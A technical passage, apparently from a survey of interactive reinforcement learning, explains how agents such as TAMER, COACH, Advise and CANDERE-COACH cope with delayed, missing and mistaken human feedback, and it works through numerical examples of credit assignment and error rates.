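| TAMER, TurtleBot | 0.033 s | 0.2 to 0.8 s, all equally likely |
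| Deep COACH, Minecraft | just over 1 s | 1 action |
| Deep TAMER, Minecraft | just over 1 s | 0.2 to 2 s, all equally likely |
| Deep TAMER, Bowling | 0.05 s | 0.2 to 4 s, all equally likely |

MacGlashan and colleagues cite 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as the typical human delay, so COACH's setting is at the fast end of that range. Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, in the video game Minecraft. They say each step lasted just over a second, although a footnote mentions four actions per second. The longer step fits better with their training sessions, which took hundreds of steps over 10 to 15 minutes.

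People supervising robots can be even slower to react. The operator in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) took an average of 2 seconds to react to undesired behaviour, during which the robot performed about 15 actions. A delay setting copied from one task to another could easily miss the right action.

Slowing the agent down can sometimes avoid the problem. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that some systems pause after every step to give the person time to respond. Arumugam and colleagues ran Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed. In Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second, Knox and Stone applied each piece of feedback to the latest action without correcting for the delay. They found that people can label single actions when several seconds separate them, but not when several actions happen every second. A real helicopter can't pause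 for feedback, though, and even in a simulator, slowing things down may change the task.

### A fixed shift and a fading trace

The simplest correction is a fixed shift. The agent keeps a list of its recent states and actions and applies each mark to the action from d steps ago. Shah and colleagues wrote TAMER this way, with d equal to 2, and GUIDE also shifts its ratings by a fixed amount. The method makes no errors as long as the trainer's lag never changes, but a mark that comes even one step later than usual goes to the wrong action.

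COACH combines a shift with an eligibility trace, a fading record of what the agent has recently done. At every step the agent updates the trace e, and when a mark f arrives it uses the trace to change the policy:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

Here s and a are the state and action from d steps ago, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first line multiplies the existing trace by λ and adds the direction that makes a more likely in s. The second line moves the policy along the trace. An action taken k steps before a therefore gets λᵏ times the full update.

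On the TurtleBot, λ was 0.95 for the ordinary buttons, which halved an action's share of the update every 13 or 14 steps, or about 0.45 seconds. For the +4 button, λ was 0.9999, so an action taken two minutes earlier would still get about 70% of the full update. None of the robot's lessons lasted that long, so pressing +4 reinforced nearly everything it had done in the lesson.

A trace suits a trainer who judges a stretch of behaviour, and some evidence suggests that people do this. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled, which can't be seen from any single action. But a trace also reinforces any mistakes the agent made along the way.

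Deep COACH keeps the shift but cuts the trace into windows. Each window holds up to ten actions since the previous mark and ends with the action that the new mark is meant for. With λ at 0.35, the last four actions, counting back, get weights of 1, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04. The agent stores the windows and trains on random samples of them. Because the policy has changed since the windows were recorded, the agent multiplies each action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. No action belongs to two windows, so one mark can't cancel another's effect on the same action.

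### Dividing the credit

Knox and Stone's TAMER instead assumes that each mark concerns exactly one action, but the agent isn't told which. The agent uses a probability density f over the possible lags between an action and its mark. An action's credit is the probability that the mark was meant for it, which is the area under f from the time since the action ended to the time since it started, both measured at the moment of the mark. The credits for all recent actions add up to 1.

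In Mountain Car, for example, each action lasted 0.15 seconds and f was flat between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a mark arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts so fast. The action before it overlaps the 0.4-second window for 0.1 seconds, so it gets 0.25 of the credit. The two before that get 0.375 each.

The density can also have a peak. Knox and Stone's example is a gamma distribution, which rises quickly to its highest point at about 0.28 seconds and then tails off. They based their thinking on a 1984 study by William Hockley, which measured how long people take to search a display. Larger displays delayed the whole range of responses. When people searched their memory instead, the fastest responses stayed about as fast and the slow ones became slower. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still uses a gamma density for trainers who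 give feedback by voice.

TAMER then compares the mark h with a weighted average of its predictions:

error = h − Σ c · H(s, a)

The sum is over the recent actions, and c is each action's credit. The agent adjusts its prediction for each action in proportion to that action's credit. Poole and Lee also describe a second version, in which the agent waits until all the marks that might concern an action have arrived, adds them up weighted by credit, and uses the total as that action's label.

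### Deep TAMER's weighted loss

Deep TAMER uses the same areas but calls them importance weights. For an action that began at time tˢ and ended at tᵉ, and feedback that arrived at tᶠ, the weight is

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = tᶠ − tᵉ to t = tᶠ − tˢ

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = w · [H(s, a) − h]²

Suppose every action lasts one second, feedback arrives at 10.0 seconds and f is flat between 0.2 and 4 seconds. The latest action ran from 9 to 10 seconds, so its lag is between 0 and 1 second. Only the part above 0.2 counts, so its weight is 0.8/3.8, or 0.21. The three actions before it, which began at 6, 7 and 8 seconds, each get a weight of 1/3.8, or 0.26. Earlier actions get zero weight, and the agent leaves them out of the update.

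Unlike TAMER, Deep TAMER trains the prediction for each action to match the mark by itself. Warnell and colleagues suggest that this better reflects the idea that a mark applies to an individual action, but it can also make correct predictions worse. For example, an agent might keep making a good move followed by a bad one, with correct predictions of +1 and −1, while the trainer's marks refer to either move equally often. Half the marks are then +1 and half are −1. TAMER compares each mark with the weighted average of the two predictions, which is 0, so its errors cancel out and the predictions stay where they are. Deep TAMER moves both predictions towards every mark, so both drift to 0.

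If the delay distribution is accurate and the agent's behaviour is varied enough, minimising TAMER's error can recover what the trainer meant, while minimising Deep TAMER's loss mixes together the feedback meant for neighbouring actions. Warnell and colleagues did not compare the two with the same network, so their experiment doesn't show how much this difference matters in practice.

### Learning from the screen in fifteen minutes

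The larger change was to the network. In Bowling, Deep TAMER's state is the two latest screen images in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers. A network would need far more feedback to learn to interpret such images from feedback alone than any trainer could give in a few minutes.

Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network beforehand, without feedback. They collected images from an agent playing at random and used them to train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each pair of images to 100 numbers and a decoder network tries to rebuild the pair from them. They then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder's 76,035 adjustable numbers. They added two layers of 16 units on top of the encoder, followed by one output for each of the game's four actions, which left only about 2,000 numbers to adjust using the trainer's feedback.

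The agent also reuses its feedback. It permanently stores every mark together with all the actions that have a weight above zero. It learns from each new mark at once, so that the trainer sees an effect, and trains on a random sample from the store every ten steps. In Bowling the trainers gave about one mark every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent made around four updates from new marks and ten from old ones. Unlike DQN's replay memory, this store is mainly meant to get more learning out of scarce feedback.

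In the experiment, published in 2018, nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training an agent for ten minutes, and then trained a new one for 15 minutes. The game ran at about 20 steps per second. The player chooses where to release the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The maximum score is 270.

On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and an expert human player after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. Two reinforcement learning methods of the time, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and Warnell and colleagues cite scores of 35 to 70 for methods that had trained for days. The original TAMER, tested with its own nine trainers, also failed.

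This was strong evidence that a person can teach a network from screen images in minutes. It was weaker evidence about which part of Deep TAMER was responsible, because the TAMER agents differed from it in loss and replay and also used a linear model, which was probably too simple for images. Bowling also suits the method, because the result of a throw is easy to judge and arrives within seconds.

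The researchers tested the delay distribution separately. Eight more people trained agents with the gamma density in place of the flat one, and their agents did clearly worse. These trainers usually responded 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that decided the throw, but less than 1% of the gamma density's area lies beyond 2 seconds, so those actions got almost no credit. The flat density, which started at 0.28 seconds in this comparison, has 54% of its area there. It also spreads each mark over more than 70 actions, but most of these occur while the ball is rolling and the agent's choice hardly matters.

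### What a wrong delay assumption costs

The harm is easiest to see in a slower task. Suppose the trainer marks every action correctly, and her marks arrive 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Arakawa and colleagues used these probabilities for their simulated trainer, but their agents assumed all three delays were equally likely.

If the agent treats each mark as immediate, 30% of the marks it assigns to an action are about that action, 60% are about the previous action and 10% are about the one before that. If it spreads each mark equally over three steps, as Deep TAMER's loss would with equal weights, the action's own share is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3, or 33%, while 30% comes from marks about the next action and 23% from marks about the previous one. The table adds two other assumptions.

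| The agent assumes | From the action itself | From the action before | From the next action | From two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 30% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Always one step | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 0, 1 or 2 steps, equally likely | 33% | 23% | 30% | 13% |
| The true probabilities | 46% | 24% | 24% | 6% |

An agent that knows the true probabilities does worse on this measure than one that always assumes a lag of one step. The action's own share is the sum, over all lags, of the assumed probability times the true one, and it is largest when the agent puts all the assumed probability on the most likely lag. But assuming a fixed lag is risky, because the share would fall to 10% if the agent always assumed two steps. Spreading the credit equally over three steps gives 33% whatever the true probabilities are, as long as no lag is longer than two steps. This protects against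 assuming the wrong lag, but spreading the credit over more steps lowers the share.

An agent can still choose correctly when the share is low. Suppose that in some state the right move deserves +1 and a wrong one deserves −1. If the neighbouring actions earn the same marks on average whichever move the agent chooses, those marks shift both predictions equally. The prediction for the right move then stays ahead by twice the move's own share, which is 0.6 if the agent assumes no delay and 1.2 if it assumes a one-step delay. The smaller gap takes more marks to detect. If the neighbours' marks are independent and equally likely to be good or bad, an agent that assumes no delay needs nearly six times as many marks as one that assumes a one-step delay.

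The trouble starts when the neighbours' marks depend on the choice. Take an agent that paces back and forth, so that every right move follows a wrong one. The labels for the right move then average out as follows:

- with no delay assumed, 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2
- with a one-step shift, 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.3 = +0.2
- with equal spreading, 0.33 − 0.53 + 0.13 = −0.07
- with the true probabilities, 0.46 − 0.48 + 0.06 = +0.04

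The wrong move gets the same numbers with the opposite sign. An agent that ignores the delay therefore learns to prefer the wrong move, even though the trainer never made a mistake. This fits with Arakawa and colleagues' finding that feedback can do more harm than good when the agent ignores its delay. Equal spreading also slightly favours the wrong move, and even the true probabilities give the two moves almost equal credit. The right move is guaranteed to get more credit, whatever its neighbours earn, only when an action's own share is above one half, as with the one-step shift.

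Arumugam and colleagues saw something like this in Minecraft. Their Deep TAMER agent could rotate left or right, and because the windows of successive marks overlapped, marks meant for one rotation were also applied to the other. The agent ended up alternating between the two. Deep COACH, whose windows don't overlap, did not have this problem, but it differs from Deep TAMER in many other ways, and two of the researchers trained it.

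TAMER's weighted average makes the choice of probabilities matter more. It recovers +1 for the right move with the true probabilities, even in the pacing example, but settles on −0.6 with equal probabilities, a much larger error than Deep TAMER's −0.07. Deep TAMER's blurring loses information but also limits the error from a bad guess, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the trainers' timing is unknown.

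### When a takeover comes late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek study lag in a different kind of human input. An expert watches the agent and takes the controls when it goes wrong, and the agent learns by imitating the expert. The takeover is a correction rather than evaluative feedback, but its timing works like a "bad" signal with an unknown delay. A late takeover also teaches the agent the wrong behaviour. If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but doesn't learn to stay on the road.

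They measured how much delayed takeovers hurt learning in a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the expert because the robot is too hard for people to control. The agent learned with HG-DAgger, an existing method that imitates the expert's actions during takeovers. With equal amounts of data, the agent earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers were prompt, 3,714 when the delay was average and 3,343 when it was long.

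One remedy is to treat the steps just before a takeover as bad. The researchers tried this with a 30-step window, but it worked poorly when they blamed every step equally, probably because many of those steps were fine. *Robot Learning on the Job* also sets aside the steps before each takeover, and bases the number of steps on its operator's 2-second reaction time.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), has no reaction time in it. It describes lag as tolerance. The expert is assumed to add up the agent's errors over a recent window and to step in when the total exceeds a threshold α. An attentive expert has a low threshold and a distracted one has a high threshold. After a takeover, the expert rates how late it was on a scale of four:

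1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious one, such as a mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to fail.
4. It had already crashed, or the expert could no longer prevent it.

The ratings let LfDI compare stretches of behaviour. A stretch that led to a takeover at threshold 3 must contain more error than one that caused no takeover at threshold 3 or below. LfDI learns a cost for each step so that the total costs of the stretches agree with these comparisons. A harmless step that happened to precede one takeover also appears in many stretches without one, so its cost stays low. The agent then learns to imitate the expert and avoid high-cost steps. To keep the costs realistic, the researchers also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the cost function to output the size of that noise.

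People supervised the agent in three driving simulations. On a four-lane highway, LfDI travelled 928 units on average before the time limit and ended 34% of its runs early by crashing or leaving the road. HG-DAgger travelled 510 units and ended 85% of its runs early. EIL, an earlier method that assumes prompt takeovers, failed in every run. At a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger completed 61%. At an intersection, the two completed about the same number of runs, but LfDI crashed less often.

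When the researchers replaced the ratings with the threshold they had asked the expert to aim for, the highway distance fell from 928 to 706, which was still farther than the other methods achieved. The highway task also had more than 2,200 takeovers, the most of any experiment, so the result may depend on a patient expert.

Zhu and colleagues argue that people are poor at giving exact delays but usually know afterwards roughly how late their feedback was. A trainer with two buttons could rate the lateness of a sample of her "bad" presses in the same way, though nobody in the experiments above tried this.

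### Measuring each trainer's delay

Each system in the first table used one delay setting for a whole group of trainers. Arumugam and colleagues say the delay depends on the trainer and the task, but they chose their setting by informal tuning. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* recommends adapting the delay setting to how much the user knows. Poole and Lee say the choice of distribution is largely unexplored.

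Researchers who study emotion and social behaviour have gone further in correcting for delay, because they often ask people to rate a recording continuously while it plays. In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), people marked when someone in a video was laughing. The researchers included six examples for which they had already timed the laughter precisely. They calculated each person's average delay on these examples and shifted all of that person's labels by that amount. They also cite earlier work in which a constant shift usually did as well as a more elaborate statistical correction.

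A trainer could calibrate an agent in the same way. Before the session, the agent would make a few scripted moves that are obviously right or wrong, and the program would time the trainer's responses. Six examples are enough to estimate the average delay but not the shape of its distribution. The scripted moves would also have to resemble the real task, because a trainer who responds to an obvious mistake in half a second may wait three seconds in a bowling game to see the pins fall.

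Another option is to estimate the delay from the feedback itself. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) describes methods that try many shifts and keep the one that best aligns the ratings with the recording. These methods are limited by assuming the same delay for every kind of event, whereas the paper's own method learns the alignment and the predictions together. A TAMER agent could test different shifts by training several H-functions, each with a different delay, and keeping the one that best predicts the trainer's next marks. This works only if the agent's behaviour varies, because during a run of good moves every mark is "good" and all the delays fit equally well.

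## Handling missing and mistaken feedback

Even when the agent matches every mark to the right action, many actions get no mark and some marks have the wrong sign. These two problems affect learning differently, so it helps to give each its own number, although researchers often describe both as randomness in the feedback. The feedback probability, p_feedback, is the chance that the trainer marks a given action. The error rate, e, is the chance that a given mark has the wrong sign. For example, a trainer who marks one action in five and is always right has a p_feedback of 0.2 and an e of 0, while a trainer who marks every action and gets a fifth of the marks wrong has a p_feedback of 1 and an e of 0.2.

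### Random gaps and selective silence

If the gaps are random, the marks that arrive are a representative sample of those the trainer would have given by marking every move. Each move's average mark stays the same, and so do the values that the H-function settles on. The agent does learn more slowly, because at a p_feedback of 0.2 it takes five times as many steps to collect the same number of marks.

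Ignoring silence loses information when the silence depends on the trainer's opinion. Suppose she marks only the moves she thinks are good, and misjudges one move in ten. She then marks right moves "good" 90% of the time and wrong moves 10% of the time, and otherwise stays silent. TAMER ignores silence, so the average mark is +1 for both kinds of move, and H predicts the same reward for each. If the agent counted silence as 0, the averages would be 0.9 for right moves and 0.1 for wrong ones.

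A trainer who never makes mistakes can cause trouble in the same way. TAMER relies on criticism to steer the agent away from bad moves. If the trainer never criticises, an agent whose first choice in some square is wrong may have no reason to try another move.

Partly selective silence also distorts the predictions of a neural network, which averages over situations it can't distinguish. If a move is right in 40% of such situations and wrong in 60%, its true average is −0.2. But if the trainer marks 80% of the right cases and only 40% of the wrong ones, her marks average (0.32 − 0.24)/0.56, or +0.14, and the agent prefers this move to one it has never tried.

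COACH is less affected by trainers who only praise or only criticise. If a trainer only praises right actions, the average feedback is 1 for right actions and 0 for wrong ones. If a trainer only criticises wrong actions, the averages are 0 and −1. Because an equal bonus on every action cancels out in COACH's update, both kinds of trainer push the policy in the same direction as one who gives feedback on every action, but at half the speed.

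### Working out what a trainer's silence means

People differ in when they stay silent. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual dog to run towards rats that appeared at 12 points around a field. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer usually gave feedback on right actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually gave feedback on both, and in six the trainer gave it mainly on wrong ones. But the researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is standard advice. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, trainers gave feedback on both kinds of action in 86% of sessions.

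An earlier paper by the same group, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) that can learn from silence. It assumes that the trainer first judges the action, getting it wrong with probability e, and then decides whether to respond. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ if she thinks the action was right and μ⁻ if she thinks it was wrong. The chance of silence is therefore

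- after a right action, (1 − e)μ⁺ + eμ⁻
- after a wrong action, eμ⁺ + (1 − e)μ⁻

For a trainer who mostly rewards, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a right move and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the agent has four moves and no idea which is right, one silence lowers the probability that its chosen move is right from 25% to about 5%. If the agent wrongly believes that the trainer mostly punishes, the same silence raises that probability to 67%. When μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information about whether the move was right.

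A second version, I-SABL, infers μ⁺ and μ⁻ during training. Once explicit marks have settled which action is right in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It uses its current guess about the right actions to work out how plausible each pair of μ values is, then uses those pairs to revise the guess, until the guess stops changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest score:

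score = α × (positive marks − negative marks) + β × silences

The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if this trainer's silence has tended to follow right actions, negative if it has tended to follow wrong ones, and close to zero if it has followed both equally.

In the first study with people, SABL assumed equal μ values and so ignored silence, but 53% of its dogs still learned the whole task, compared with 17% for a TAMER-like learner that averaged the marks and 19% for one that also counted silences as 0. SABL's advantage must have come from how it uses explicit marks. A learner that picks the highest average chooses an action with one mistaken "good" over an action with ten "goods" and one "bad". SABL chooses the second because it in effect counts the surplus of "goods" over "bads". It also uses only the last mark given after each action, which lets a trainer correct a slip.

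The second study tested whether learning from a trainer's silence helps. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Only 26 people completed a session, and most trainers in this study had experience with dogs and tended to stay silent after mistakes. I-SABL should help most with trainers like these.

Loftin and colleagues also ran a simulation in a 15-by-15 grid, where the agent had to work out which of 192 possible tasks the simulated trainer was teaching. The trainer followed the model exactly. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the task.

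| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, correct assumption | SABL, assuming silence means nothing | SABL, opposite assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 65 | 153 | failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 51 | 191 | failed in most runs |

Ignoring the trainer's silence more than doubled the learning time, and misreading it usually prevented learning. Inferring the trainer's habit added little time by comparison. I-SABL also needed only 15 pieces of explicit feedback from the trainer who mostly punished, compared with 54 from the one who mostly rewarded, because an agent makes fewer mistakes to punish as it improves.

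Both versions assume that a trainer's habit stays the same for the whole session. In the first volunteer study, 85% of sessions fitted that assumption, and the most common change was from ignoring mistakes to punishing them. But people also stop praising a move that the agent has mastered. If I-SABL has learned early on that silence means "wrong", it will count later silence against a move even when the trainer is happy with the move or has left.

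*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested fixed interpretations of silence, using feedback from 26 people. The participants watched videos of Pac-Man that paused after every move, but they gave no feedback 30% of the time. Agents learned best when the algorithm treated silence as "good", even if participants had been told it would count as "bad". This may reflect the quality of play more than what participants meant, because the researchers had played the recorded games themselves, reasonably well, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". Together with the dog trainers' habits, the result is a reason to infer what silence means for each trainer and task.

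Silence can also mean that the trainer isn't sure. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assume that the chance of praise is highest for the best action and falls along a bell curve as actions get further from it, while the chance of criticism rises. Their algorithm estimates the width of the curve for each trainer. Forty people used it to set a lamp to their preferred brightness, out of ten levels, for reading, watching videos and talking. It took 6.0 steps per activity, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 7.9 when people chose the levels directly. The method suits brightness levels because they have a natural order, unlike the four moves in a maze.

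### What sign errors do to the H-function

Now suppose the trainer marks every move but makes sign errors. If the correct mark is f, the agent receives f with probability 1 − e and −f with probability e. An H-function that minimises squared error settles on the average of the marks it receives, which is

(1 − e) × f + e × (−f) = (1 − 2e) f

When 15% of the feedback is wrong, H is 0.7 for a move that deserves +1 and −0.7 for one that deserves −1. Every prediction shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the actions, which is all TAMER uses, stays the same. At 50% errors every prediction is zero, and above 50% the ranking reverses.

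The errors still slow learning, because they narrow the gap between the average marks for right and wrong moves and make the marks more erratic. The number of marks the agent needs to detect the gap is roughly proportional to [1 − (1 − 2e)²] / (1 − 2e)², where e is the probability that a mark is wrong.

| Error rate | H for a right move | Marks needed, relative to 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
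| 15% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 23 |

Loftin and colleagues estimated the error rate at 8.5% for their volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk experiments. One participant kept mixing up the buttons, and another had trouble with timing. These rates are low, but the task was easy because anyone could see which way the dog should have run. In a harder task, the trainer may not know the right answer. A program that interprets her facial expressions as feedback can also add errors.

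### Errors that favour one sign or one situation

The uniform shrinkage depends on all marks being equally prone to error. People praise too freely, so the rate a at which wrong moves get a mistaken "good" may be higher than the rate b at which right moves get a mistaken "bad". A right move then has an average mark of 1 − 2b and a wrong one has −1 + 2a. The gap between them is 2(1 − a − b), so the right move has the higher average as long as a + b < 1.

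Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same threshold for language models that learn from an imperfect automatic checker. They trained a model to write Python programs and corrupted the checker's verdicts by varying amounts. Accuracy rose when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that when a + b is less than 1, noise affects only the speed of learning, not the final result. This matches the H-function calculation, although human trainers get tired, unlike a checker that can test a program thousands of times.

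An agent that learns from a person can go wrong well before the threshold. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.05, a right move averages 0.9 and a wrong one averages 0.2. An agent that has tried only the wrong move will prefer it to the right one, whose H is still at its starting value of zero. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback*, or *UWU* (2025), examines whether a robot's appearance is related to this positive bias. Loftin and colleagues found no significant difference in how people used silence when training a dog and when training a robot.

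A designer who knows both rates can remove the bias by replacing each mark h with

(h − a + b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, "good" then counts as +1.3 and the rarer "bad" as −4.4, which returns the averages to +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a program that judges from the screen whether an agent has finished its task. The larger numbers make learning more erratic, and the correction requires accurate error rates.

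Errors that depend on the situation are harder to correct, though some are fairly harmless. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes simulated teachers who make mistakes mainly on close comparisons from those who make them on easy and hard ones alike. With the first kind of teacher, the agent mostly confuses options of similar value. *COLLIE* (2026) randomises labels only near the edges of unsafe areas, where a person would be least certain, and its method still works.

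A misunderstanding is worse. Suppose the goal lies behind a wall, so the right move is a detour away from it and the wrong move heads straight for it. The trainer criticises the right move 70% of the time and praises the wrong one 40% of the time. If praise counts as +1 and criticism as −1, the right move averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the wrong move averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent learns to walk into the wall. More feedback doesn't correct this, because it only makes these averages more precise. This can happen even if the trainer is right in 90% of the squares.

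### Policy Shaping and the trainer's consistency

An H-function records the average mark but not how many marks lie behind it. If a trainer is right 80% of the time, H for a right move settles at 0.6, and it may be 0.6 after five marks or after 500. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, designed Advise to become more confident as the marks accumulate. It uses a consistency parameter C, the probability that a mark is correct, which is 1 − e in the notation above. If Δ is the number of positive marks for an action minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is right is

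C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8 and a surplus of 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. The agent starts with even odds. Each "good" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "bad" divides them by 4, so two "goods" give odds of 16 to 1. Twelve "goods" and ten "bads" give the same odds.

The full method also assumes that each state has only one right action, so praise for one action counts against the others. It then multiplies the feedback probabilities by the agent's estimate of how likely each action is to be best. Suppose the agent estimates from experience that the first of two actions has a 30% chance of being best. If that action has a surplus of 2 and the other has received no feedback, the combined odds are 0.3 × 16 to 0.7, which makes the first action 87% likely to be best. Advise does not treat silence as evidence, so p_feedback does not appear in the formula.

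Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with three other ways of adding feedback to the same learner, all of which first turn the marks into numerical rewards. With perfect marks after every action, Advise improved most in both games. When only 55% of the marks were correct, Advise performed about as well as the agent with no feedback, while in Pac-Man the other three methods did worse than that agent, one of them far worse. When half the actions were marked and 80% of the marks were correct, one of the other methods did better than Advise in Pac-Man, but Advise did better in Frogger.

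The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Advise was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned on perfect feedback. When the researchers retested one of these methods with different settings, it did best with large rewards when feedback was reliable and small ones when it was unreliable. This supports their main point that a designer has to retune such methods whenever the trainer or the task changes, while C depends only on the trainer.

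Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise the wrong value of C. The true value was 0.8, and the trainer marked half the actions. An estimate of 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless, because a surplus of 2 then raises the probability only to 0.60. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a poor policy, especially when marks are rare. With an estimate close to 1, a single mistaken "wrong" practically rules out the right move, and if the agent then avoids that move, the trainer can't correct the mistake. They recommend an estimate slightly above the true value.

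Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for their 26 participants without measuring it. On the two Pac-Man boards, agents averaged 462 and 413 points over 1,000 games with the participants' marks, 444 and 372 with a simulated trainer's, and 426 and 354 with none. The simulated trainer's marks led to lower scores than the participants' because it criticised every way of winning but one, whereas a person could approve of several. But the participants marked recordings at a slow pace, so the experiment did not test marks given to a live agent.

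Advise's main weakness is its assumption that errors are independent. As Cederborg and colleagues point out, someone who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again. If the trainer in the detour example praises the wrong move ten times because of one misunderstanding, Advise with a C of 0.8 calculates odds of about a million to one in favour of that move.

### Filtering out suspicious marks

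In a large task the agent may never see the same state twice, so it can't count marks state by state. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, use a second neural network to judge whether each mark is plausible. They first train this classifier on a small set of correct marks, so that it can predict the mark for a given state and action. The agent then stores its noisy marks and repeats the following steps on random samples of them:

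1. The classifier compares each received mark with its own prediction, and the program sorts the marks from least to most surprising.
2. If the trainer's error rate is 30%, the program keeps the least surprising 70%.
3. It reverses the sign of some of the most surprising marks and drops the rest. With only two possible marks, the opposite of a wrong one must be right.
4. The agent updates its policy with the kept and reversed marks, using Deep COACH, and the classifier trains on them too.

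The three test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. A program with an expert policy acted as the trainer, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of its marks at random. With unlimited feedback, plain Deep COACH learned to balance the pole even with 40% of the marks flipped, though slowly, which is consistent with the calculation above. When the researchers limited the number of marks, Deep COACH performed worse and eventually lost what it had learned, so filtering matters most when marks are scarce.

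With limited marks and 30% errors, CANDERE-COACH did better on all three tasks than both Deep COACH and a version of Deep COACH that started with the same correct marks. At 40% errors it still had the best average scores, but its pole balancing was unstable and its landing score fell short of the 200 points that count as a success. Without the step that reverses marks, the method failed the landing task even at 30%. A version built on Deep TAMER balanced the pole well at 30% but much less well at 40%.

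The correct starting marks are important, but only a few are needed. In one pole-balancing test with 30% errors and no reversal, 25 correct starting marks were enough, and the proportion of kept marks that were correct rose to about 95%. With 40% errors, the method failed with 25 and needed 30. When the starting marks were also noisy, the full method worked with 10% or 20% errors but began to fail at 30%. *CleanRM* (2026) also combines noisy feedback with a few clean examples, to train reward models for language models.

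Li and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the error rate. The designer could estimate it by showing the trainer the 30 or so situations with known answers and counting her mistakes. But if her true rate is 30%, an estimate from 30 marks will typically be off by about eight percentage points.

The method was not tested with people, whose errors are unlikely to be evenly spread. The filter flags surprising marks, so it will stop catching a mistake that a trainer makes consistently, unless the correct starting marks happen to cover it. The method also assumes that the correct mark for each action in each state never changes during training. Yet MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for trainers who praise a move early on and criticise it later. When such a trainer raises her standards, the filter may treat her new criticism as an error and turn it back into praise.

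## Reading faces, voices and other natural reactions as feedback

A trainer who presses a key chooses whether to send praise or criticism. If the agent watches her face instead, a program has to infer which she means, which can introduce errors that don't occur with key presses. Researchers accept these errors because natural reactions require no effort from the trainer. People who train agents with buttons give plenty of feedback at first and little later on, but they may keep smiling and frowning for as long as they watch.

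### From a reaction to a mark

A program that learns from natural reactions has five jobs:

1. Sense the reaction with a camera, a microphone or electrodes.
2. Classify it, for example as happiness or anger.
3. Decide whether it concerns the agent at all.
4. Turn it into a value, such as +1 or −1.
5. Match it to an action.

Systems that read natural reactions fail mostly by missing them. Some spontaneous expressions last less than half a second, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, warn that vision systems trained on posed, exaggerated faces may not detect them. If the system misses reactions at random, the agent only learns more slowly. But if it detects broad smiles and misses slight frowns, a trainer who rewards and punishes equally will appear to mostly reward.

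Misclassifying a reaction can give the feedback the wrong sign, but some errors are harmless, such as mistaking anger for disgust when both count as −1.

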